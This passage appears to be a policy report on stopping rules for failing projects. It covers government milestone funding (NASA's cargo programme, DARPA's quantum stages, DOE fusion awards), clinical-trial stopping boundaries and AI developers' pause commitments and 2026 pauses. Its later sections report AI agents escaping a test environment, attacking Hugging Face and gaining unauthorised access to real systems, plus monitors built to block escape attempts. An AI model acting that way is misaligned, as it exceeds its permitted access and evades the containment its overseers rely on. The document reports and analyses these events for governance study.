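Heath's own experiments, published in 1995, found the opposite mistake. People who have set a budget for a project sometimes quit when they reach it, even though finishing is worth more than the small remaining cost. A government that strictly obeyed a cap on a programme's total spending could likewise cancel it when it was nearly finished.

Most of the experiments on remedies could not have detected this mistake, because stopping was always the right choice in them. A remedy that made managers drop every product, good or bad, would have scored best. To test whether a stopping rule improves decisions, experimenters would need to include projects that should continue despite bad news. Governments face many such projects. The Excalibur shell was one, and the National Ignition Facility may be another.

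### From the classroom to the ministry

An obvious objection to these studies is that they are half-hour exercises with imaginary money, often done by students. The use of students is probably a smaller problem than the short, hypothetical task. When Biyalogorsky and colleagues repeated a control condition from the 1997 study, 12 of their 20 participants dropped the product, compared with 27 of the 41 senior managers in the original. Sleesman and colleagues also found that students and working professionals escalated to about the same degree.

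The setting of these exercises is harder to defend. Nobody in them loses a job for stopping, answers to a legislature for carrying on, or negotiates with a contractor. Participants can ignore a stopping rule without penalty, whereas a Secretary who ignored the Nunn-McCurdy Act would be breaking the law. But real officials have careers and constituents to protect, which could make them more reluctant to stop than a student is. State programmes also tend to be novel, and Schmidt and Calantone's *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* found that managers become strongly committed to innovative products and often keep investing in them as they fail.

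The valve company could also sell its machinery, whereas a half-built rocket or accelerator is worth very little to anyone else. Finishing one is therefore more often the right choice, and the share of managers who wrongly kept the valve is weak evidence of how many government waivers are mistakes.

Evidence from real organisations gives some support to the finding about new decision makers. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite research on commercial lending in which a change of decision maker reduced escalation without eliminating it. Guenzel's work on mergers found that sunk costs mattered mainly under the chief executive who had made the deal. But new leaders often arrive because something has gone wrong, and may have orders to cut, so a simple comparison of old and new leaders will tend to overstate how much the change of leader itself reduces escalation.

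Stopping rules that people set for themselves have hardly been tested outside the laboratory. Liang cites a 2014 study by Sarangee and colleagues in which none of the teams developing new products reported using a stopping rule to guard against escalation.

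## Which arrangements have cut off money when milestones were missed?

Governments have cut off money most cleanly when they paid several companies in instalments and owed nothing for a missed milestone. NASA dropped a rocket company in 2007 after paying about 16 per cent of the sum it had promised. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is reviewing companies' quantum computers in stages, and three companies have so far not advanced to the next stage. But both programmes continued without those companies.

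### NASA's cargo competition

In August 2006 NASA chose two companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station under its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme. SpaceX could earn up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $206.8 million. Each agreement set a fixed payment for each technical or financial milestone, and NASA paid only once the company had reached that milestone.

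The financial milestones existed because NASA would pay only part of the cost. According to FlightGlobal, Rocketplane Kistler first planned to raise $416 million in three rounds by February 2008. Its partners put in $40 million. In February 2007 NASA agreed to merge the other two rounds into a single $500 million round, due in May. The company missed that deadline and then promised the money by the end of July.

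Rocketplane Kistler never closed the funding round and also missed an early technical milestone, as *Rocketplane Kistler Appeals NASA Decision to Terminate COTS Agreement* reports. NASA gave the required 30 days' notice on 7 September and ended the agreement on 18 October. The company had received $32.1 million, according to SpaceNews, and NASA offered the remaining $174.7 million in a new competition. Orbital Sciences won that competition in February 2008, and by the end of 2013 both Orbital and SpaceX had delivered cargo to the station.

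Alan Lindenmoyer, who ran the NASA programme, says in *Time Runs out for RpK; New COTS Competition Starts Immediately* that his office had spent a year giving the company "every opportunity to succeed". Almost five months passed between the missed deadline and the termination, but the delay cost NASA little because it owed nothing while it waited. The Air Force, by contrast, kept paying for its logistics system ECSS while officials collected the evidence against it.

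It also helped that anyone could check whether the company had met the milestone of raising $500 million from investors, and that those investors had no reason to protect NASA's choice of contractor.

NASA was more lenient with the two remaining companies. Both were behind schedule when GAO testified to Congress in 2011, and NASA had recently added $300 million to the programme, tied to new milestones for reducing risk. NASA eventually spent $788 million on COTS, 58 per cent more than the $500 million it had set aside in 2006. That increase was proportionally larger than the VIPER rover's overrun, though the extra money paid for extra work.

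### Three stages for quantum computers

Quantum computers use the quantum behaviour of very small systems, called qubits, to do calculations that may be impractical on ordinary machines. DARPA began its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in July 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a useful one by 2033. A computer counts as useful if its computations are worth more than it costs.

DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), an invitation to new applicants, sets out the stages:

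| Stage | What DARPA examines | Expected length | Most a company can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the concept is plausible | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | The research plan and its risks | About 12 months | $15 million |
| C | Whether the machine can be built and will work | About 36 months | $300 million |

Payments within a stage also depend on milestones. In Stage A a company can receive up to $150,000 for the opening meeting, $500,000 for a design review in the fourth month and $350,000 for the final report. DARPA then decides whether to invite the company to negotiate the next stage. If DARPA does not, the contract expires without anyone having to cancel it.

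The reviewers come from a separate team of government and outside experts. An organisation that joins the team may be barred from competing. DARPA judges each proposal against published criteria, not against the other proposals. These criteria are fairly general, such as technical merit and a realistic budget, and none sets a number that a design must reach. In this report's terms, the stages are review gates with a lot of discretion.

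In April 2025, DARPA selected 18 companies for Stage A and named 16 of them (DARPA, 2025). In November it advanced 11 to Stage B. Two of the other five had been bought, Atlantic Quantum by Google and Oxford Ionics by IonQ, another entrant. The remaining three, Alice & Bob, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Rigetti, were not among the 11. DARPA therefore advanced 79 per cent of the 14 named companies that were still independent.

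Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ moved on to Stage C in October 2026, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had entered through an earlier pilot programme (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). The other seven were still in Stage B, but their year was not yet over, so they can't be counted as failures. Companies in Stage C are not guaranteed the full sum either. IonQ's agreement runs through 2029, and most of the money depends on future appropriations and further decisions by DARPA (Edwards, 2026, *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage*).

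DARPA does not seem to hold companies strictly to the timetable. Google joined Stage A in September 2025, and DARPA still listed it there 13 months later, although the list is not always up to date.

Leaving the initiative also did not mean losing federal support. Rigetti said in November 2025 that it was still talking to DARPA and hoped to enter Stage B within months. In May 2026 it instead signed a letter of intent with the Commerce Department for up to $100 million over three years, in return for a stake in the company. The most it could have earned in Stage A was $1 million.

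*We all want Quantum Benchmarks*, a commentary on the industry blog Quantum Frontier, suggests that the Commerce Department may have wanted Rigetti's chip factory, whatever the merits of the company's plan for a large quantum computer. That would be a respectable reason, but it means that a company can fail one agency's test and get more money from another, which weakens the threat of losing funding.

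### Paying fusion companies on delivery

The Department of Energy modelled its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program partly on COTS. It selected eight companies in May 2023 and committed $46 million to the first 18 months. The companies pay at least half the cost of each milestone. According to the department's *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2025), companies receive the federal share only after independent experts have verified the result.

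Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) describes "protracted negotiations" over the milestones that lasted until June 2024, more than a year after the selection. An agency that wants clear criteria in advance probably has to accept some delay like this, because the company knows its payments depend on the wording.

The main test of the first period was a preliminary design for a power plant, together with a plan for developing the technology. The results so far are:

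| Company | Milestones the department has approved |
|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Three for its demonstration machine, then the plant design and the plan |
| Thea Energy | Early technical milestones, then the plant design |
| Xcimer Energy | Earlier milestones, then the plant design and the plan, in June 2026 |
| Zap Energy | Plant design, by May 2026 |
| Focused Energy, Realta Fusion | Early technical milestones, by January 2025 |
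| Tokamak Energy, Type One Energy | None by January 2025 |

The designs were due around the end of 2025, so Zap Energy and Xcimer got their approvals roughly six months after the due date. The reviews may account for some of that time. There seems to be no public record of the department dropping any of the eight. Xcimer has since signed a new agreement for up to $30.5 million, again payable by milestone, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026).

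Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the milestones are, because the department usually keeps the numerical targets that companies must meet confidential to protect commercial secrets. A company that always passes may be doing excellent work, or it may have negotiated easy targets.

The federal money is also a small part of what these companies spend. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* says the company is covering more than two-thirds of the cost of its current milestones, and mentions a new private investment of $1 billion. If the company missed a milestone, taxpayers would be protected, but it would be very unlikely to stop work. The embarrassment might harm it more than the lost payment, since these companies use the department's approval to attract investors.

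A company can also meet every milestone and still lose its funding. Later phases depend on Congress, and the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposed cutting fusion funding by roughly $40 million (Marshall, 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*).

### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers have thought harder than most about stopping rules, because patients may suffer if a trial goes on too long. In a large trial, some patients get the new treatment and others get a comparison, often a placebo. A board of doctors and statisticians independent of the trial's funder reviews the results at set intervals. The people running the trial do not see how the two groups compare, so they can't become attached to a promising trend or change the threshold for stopping to suit it.

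The boundary has to allow for repeated looks at the data. If researchers check the data on a useless drug five times, each time with the usual 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as the data accumulate, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

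Suppose a trial will enrol 2,000 patients, half of them on the drug, and one in five patients on the placebo dies. With five evenly spaced looks, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for benefit works out roughly like this:

| Patients so far | Deaths on placebo | Stop if deaths on the drug are at or below | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| 800 | 80 | 46 | 43% |
| 1,200 | 120 | 85 | 29% |
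| 1,600 | 160 | 125 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 164 | 18% |

If the drug group has 30 deaths at the first look, a reduction of a quarter, the trial continues because chance could easily produce such a gap among 400 patients. The same reduction at the fourth look would stop the trial. Boards usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

The cost limits on weapons and spacecraft do not change as evidence about a programme accumulates. The Pentagon's threshold for a critical breach is the same in a programme's second year as in its tenth. Deciding when to stop is difficult because the evidence is weakest early on, when stopping would save the most money. Small first stages help because waiting for better evidence then costs less.

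Clinical trials quite often end early, but usually for reasons other than the treatment passing a preset threshold for benefit. Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues followed 1,017 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. They reported in 2014 that about a quarter had stopped early, most commonly because too few patients enrolled. Victor Montori and colleagues found in 2005 that about 1 per cent of the trials in leading medical journals had stopped early for benefit.

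Boards sometimes overturn what doctors believe. In 1989 a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat stopped giving patients two of the drugs because more patients were dying on them than on the placebo. Doctors had been prescribing both because they expected them to prevent deaths.

### Which features matter?

These arrangements have some or all of four features: several competitors, small stakes at each stage, stopping as the default, and an assessor with nothing to gain or lose from the result. COTS had all four, at least for the financing milestone. But some programmes with one or more of these features have still continued.

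Competition helps an agency stop funding a company only if a competitor is doing better. NASA could drop Rocketplane Kistler more easily because SpaceX was meeting its milestones. Competition helped much less in 2011, when SpaceX and Orbital were both late. NASA could have stopped supporting one, but it would then have depended on the other, which was not ready either.

Funding a project in small stages doesn't guarantee that a failing one will be stopped either. Japan's Fifth Generation computing project ran through all three of its stages because nobody had specified a result that would end it. Stages limit how much a government can lose before it reviews a project, but officials still need criteria for deciding whether to stop.

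American weapons programmes in critical breach also stop by default, but certification works as a waiver. NASA had a similar option in COTS because it could renegotiate the milestones, as it did in February 2007. A certified weapons programme gets its funding back, whereas Rocketplane Kistler got a new deadline and still had to meet it before NASA paid. Withholding payment until the milestone is met is probably the most useful of the four features, because it protects the public even when officials hesitate.

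Decision-makers can ignore an independent measurer. The Pentagon approved more money for ECSS despite the concerns of its own cost-estimating office. Experiments suggest that people new to a decision are more willing to stop a project, but an outsider who only measures doesn't make that decision. Even trial boards usually only advise the sponsor, who makes the decision.

The people measuring the results may also have good reasons to continue. In CHARM, a trial of the heart drug candesartan, an early difference in deaths crossed the boundary for stopping early because of benefit, but the monitoring board let the trial continue. The difference had shrunk by the end, when 23 per cent of patients on the drug had died, against 25 per cent on the placebo. If the board had stopped the trial at the boundary, doctors would have greatly overestimated the drug's benefit.

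This evidence comes from few cases. Rocketplane Kistler is the only clear example here of a government ending an agreement over a missed milestone. The company missed a fundraising milestone, which is easier to judge than whether a rocket design is sound. The fusion programme is structured like COTS but has not yet had to make such a decision in public.

### Do these designs suit only programmes that can be divided?

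A reasonable objection to this approach is that most troubled programmes are not like COTS. NASA could fund two cargo craft and accept the failure of one, but no government will build two aircraft carriers to see which turns out better, and a half-built carrier is useless.

However, a government can pay for evidence in stages even when the machine is useless until it is finished, as a quantum computer or a carrier is. DARPA checks the concept for a quantum computer and then the plan before it pays for tests of the hardware. If all 18 companies in Stage A and all 11 in Stage B had received the maximum, DARPA would have spent $183 million. Six companies in Stage C could receive up to $1.8 billion in total. DARPA can therefore screen all the companies for about a tenth of what the last stage might cost.

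Most of the money is still in the last stage, which is a weakness. A company that completes every stage can receive $316 million, 95 per cent of it in Stage C. Cheap early stages also help only if they test the right thing. The Nova experiments that preceded the National Ignition Facility were such a stage, but some tested a design that the new machine would not use.

The need for private money limits these arrangements more. COTS and the fusion programme work because companies will pay much of the cost themselves, hoping to sell launches or electricity. In Stage C, DARPA pays no more than half of a company's yearly research costs. Sentinel, the new nuclear missile, has only one possible customer, so a contractor that had to finance it and got nothing for a missed milestone would charge far more for the risk or refuse the work.

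A company paid on delivery might also hide its problems, as the contractors on the A-12 attack aircraft did. Payment on delivery is safe only if somebody outside the programme can check what the company has delivered, and few people could check the A-12 because it was secret.

DARPA can accept failure by every participant, because that result would still answer its question. Its *Stage B Selection* (2025) allows for the possibility that "even no participants" will show a path to a useful machine. Most programme offices can't accept that outcome. The Air Force, for example, would still need a missile if all its contractors failed.

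## What have AI developers promised to pause, and who decides?

Several AI developers have promised to stop developing or releasing a model that becomes too dangerous. Each company measures the danger itself, decides what to do about it and can rewrite its promise. Anthropic dropped the best-known of these promises in February 2026 and now commits to delay in only two narrow situations. State laws and a European code make developers publish their rules and in some cases follow them, but developers can still weaken most of those rules.

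A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer trains it, then deploys it by releasing it to customers or letting staff use it. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on dangerous models. It sets *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and states what the developer will do when a model reaches one. If the planned response includes a halt, the framework contains a *conditional pause commitment*.

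These commitments can be read like statutes, by asking what triggers them, who measures the trigger, who decides, what happens next, which exceptions apply and who may amend the text.

### Anthropic's first promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels that required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up with the models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also interprets the policy as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

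Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the company specified levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. So for the most dangerous models, Anthropic had promised to wait for safeguards it had not yet described. The policy also allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly.

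### Version 2

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But instead of relying on tests specified in advance, as the first version had, it required Anthropic to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. No fixed score could now force a pause, but Anthropic had the burden of proof if there was doubt about a model.

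The new version also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest round three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses added minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. Few regulated companies can extend their own deadlines after missing one, though longer intervals may well produce better tests.

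Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for prompt action to reduce the risk if the safeguards for a model were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures. If those fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model and stop training comparable or stronger ones until its security was adequate.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the old policy's strictness when it describes it as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

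Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic put level 3 into force the same month, so it relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users, not from the few employees able to steal a model.

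### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demanding safety standards are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version replaces the general promise to pause with a roadmap, risk reports and outside review.

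The roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and calls "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, was to become better at finding *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bounty scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026. If it had failed, it would have had to admit this publicly, but not to stop anything.

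Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a report on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to assess the danger from models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether each report is adequate and whether development should continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can appoint directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

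Outside review is required when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted important information. The trust can also demand a review of any report, which may be public or private. The reviewer sees almost everything and gives an opinion but cannot order a pause.

An early example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The non-profit evaluator agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers could not check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

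The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and the public report put the acceleration at less than that. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

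Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps two commitments to delay, both in an appendix. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research.

The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic needs nine months to make that argument but is only six months ahead of its nearest rival. If Anthropic waits and the rival does not, the rival will catch up within six months, and Anthropic may then proceed without having made the argument.

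The second commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong case for that model's safety. Anthropic must then delay until it can make an equally strong case. The obligation does not apply if even one of these competitors is careless. Neither commitment therefore covers the most worrying situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is reckless.

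Anthropic can still choose to pause. It said so explicitly in version 3.1, and the July text adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This is a statement of intent, and nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

The trigger has also changed since February. By July it would be met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress sped up dramatically, probably because of automation. The second condition requires twice the earlier rate of progress, or two normal years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

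The July revision made the threshold harder to meet in one respect. If automation greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress dwindle and the overall pace stays the same, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that the threshold should capture self-reinforcing progress, and that a steady pace might simply continue. But the policy also lets Anthropic act on acceleration it expects but has not yet observed. Zinner reports that Anthropic did so on 10 November, when it told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Under the policy, that finding alone does not require a delay.

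Later that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the wording and considers the period absurdly short. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). But the promise is unusually easy to check because it has a fixed length and does not depend on anyone's estimate of danger.

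### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic's main argument for the February revision is that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic also found the thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, stronger models exist. Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report from the research institute RAND that calls the highest level of security for model weights, the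 files that make up a trained model, "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it argues that changing the policy openly before reaching them was more honest.

Some defenders add that critics expected too much of the original policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helped develop the idea, lists a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal". The hope was to prepare the ground for regulation and build agreement about the risks.

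The critics' best argument is that Anthropic promised to stop if its models became too capable for its safeguards, then withdrew the promise as that became more likely. Two weeks before the withdrawal, it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety argument rather than a pause, but the next threshold was stricter. The Pentagon once avoided breaches of the weapons law in a similar way, by revising the baseline beforehand.

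Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the new approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the purpose of tying oneself to the mast, as Ulysses did, is to keep a commitment that one expects to want to break later.

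People disagree about how firm the promise ever was. An earlier critic complained in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that the policy did not strictly require pausing and that Anthropic presented it misleadingly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an older description of such policies, under which developers would delay "if needed" to get safeguards ready. The commenter finds it odd to read this as "unless others are not delaying".

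One way to judge the dispute is by whether Anthropic could have foreseen its reasons for changing course. It could certainly have foreseen competition, which the footnote in version 2 discusses. The ambiguity of the tests is better evidence that it had learned something, although under version 2 doubt already counted against the company. The critics therefore seem largely right that Anthropic gave up a promise in the kind of situation the promise was meant for. However, Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it announced and explained the change.

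If pausing alone would hand the lead to reckless developers, Anthropic could do harm by keeping its promise. But it wrote in February that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a forecast. In November, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He supported a slower pace, however, and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

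### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and has two main levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. Read strictly, the halt could end once OpenAI had specified these measures, though it would still need safeguards during development.

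OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for a model called Astra, and paused some internal work on the model.

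An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses OpenAI's models and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule the leadership. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

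The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less definite. It says the company may put deployment or further development on hold if the available safeguards are not enough for a model. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the safety case for a release is adequate. The framework also says that Google's adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

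Meta made a blunter commitment in its February 2025 framework, to stop developing any model that reaches the framework's critical threshold if Meta cannot reduce the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. A model might therefore not count if attackers could already use another company's equally dangerous one.

### The Seoul commitments

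At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all four discussed here, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

This pledge has no exception for competition, so it is stricter than most of the companies' own frameworks. It is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's current policy, which lets the company continue despite a high absolute risk if its own contribution to that risk is small. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic could reply that it decides what counts as intolerable, and the pledge gives nobody the power to settle that dispute.

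### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law does not require the framework to include a pause, and a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic has also separated its legal obligations from its broader promises. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. California probably cannot enforce a promise as part of that framework if it appears only in the voluntary policy.

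New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature originally voted to ban releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been an actual stopping rule. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. A developer that signs it must define an acceptable level of risk and must not continue developing or selling a model that exceeds it. The developer may revise its framework but must explain the changes to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act behind the code is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, so a regulator can now challenge a developer's own definition of acceptable risk.

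The table sets out the companies' promises, without the law:

| Promise | Trigger | Measured by | Decided by | Consequence | Exceptions | Amended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 1 and 2 | Model needs safeguards that are not ready | Anthropic | Chief executive and policy officer | Pause in training; limits on use | Emergencies; in version 2, unsafe rivals | Anthropic's board |
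| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Automated-research threshold, plus a clear lead or careful rivals | Anthropic, with some outside review | Chief executive and policy officer | Delay until the safety case is ready | Lead disappears; one rival is careless | Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical level | OpenAI | Leadership; board committee can overrule | Halt until safeguards are specified | Rival releases an unsafe system | OpenAI |
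| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Safeguards not enough for a dangerous model | Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Possible hold | Others do not adopt similar rules | Google |
| Meta, February 2025 | Critical threshold | Meta | Meta's leadership | Stop development | Risk is reducible or not unique to the model | Meta |
| Seoul, 2024 | Risk above the company's own threshold | Each company | Each company | No development or deployment | None | No procedure; companies set the thresholds |

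## What happened when AI developers reached their thresholds?

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra after finding that the model might have reached a written danger threshold, and released it within a month. This is the clearest case so far of a developer holding back a model because of such a threshold. Most other pauses that year followed security incidents or a company's own decision to be more careful. Each developer decided for itself when to resume.

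### Anthropic's level 3 safeguards

In May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4, it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under its policy, that ability was the threshold for level 3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model.

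Anthropic did not stop anything, because its policy called for a pause only if the safeguards were not ready, and it judged that they were. A good threshold may work this way, since the prospect of a pause gives a company a reason to prepare. But Anthropic had narrowed its level 3 security standard eight days earlier, and no outsider had to agree that it met the narrower standard.

OpenAI did something similar in June 2025. As its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and more testing.

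### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another incident involving Claude in August.

OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) of its latest models intended for release.

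Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It resumed its own tests after building a monitor that blocks attempts to escape, and the outside tests resumed under new security practices. Most of the training had restarted by 31 August, but some environments still needed a review or a better monitor.

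The public learned of Anthropic's pauses late. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was still arguing that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Its own pauses had probably begun by then, since they followed the July incidents. Neither company tied its first response to a capability threshold, so outsiders could not have told from the published frameworks that a pause was due.

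Some of the most specific stopping rules were internal. In April, before these incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning.

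Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms. Like a waiver, these dismissals let flawed environments stay in training longer than they should have.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that, based on its own tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

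Eleven days later OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. A significant number of other tasks remained paused until they could move to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It had released the model by 4 September, though at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

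OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

### Threshold or incident?

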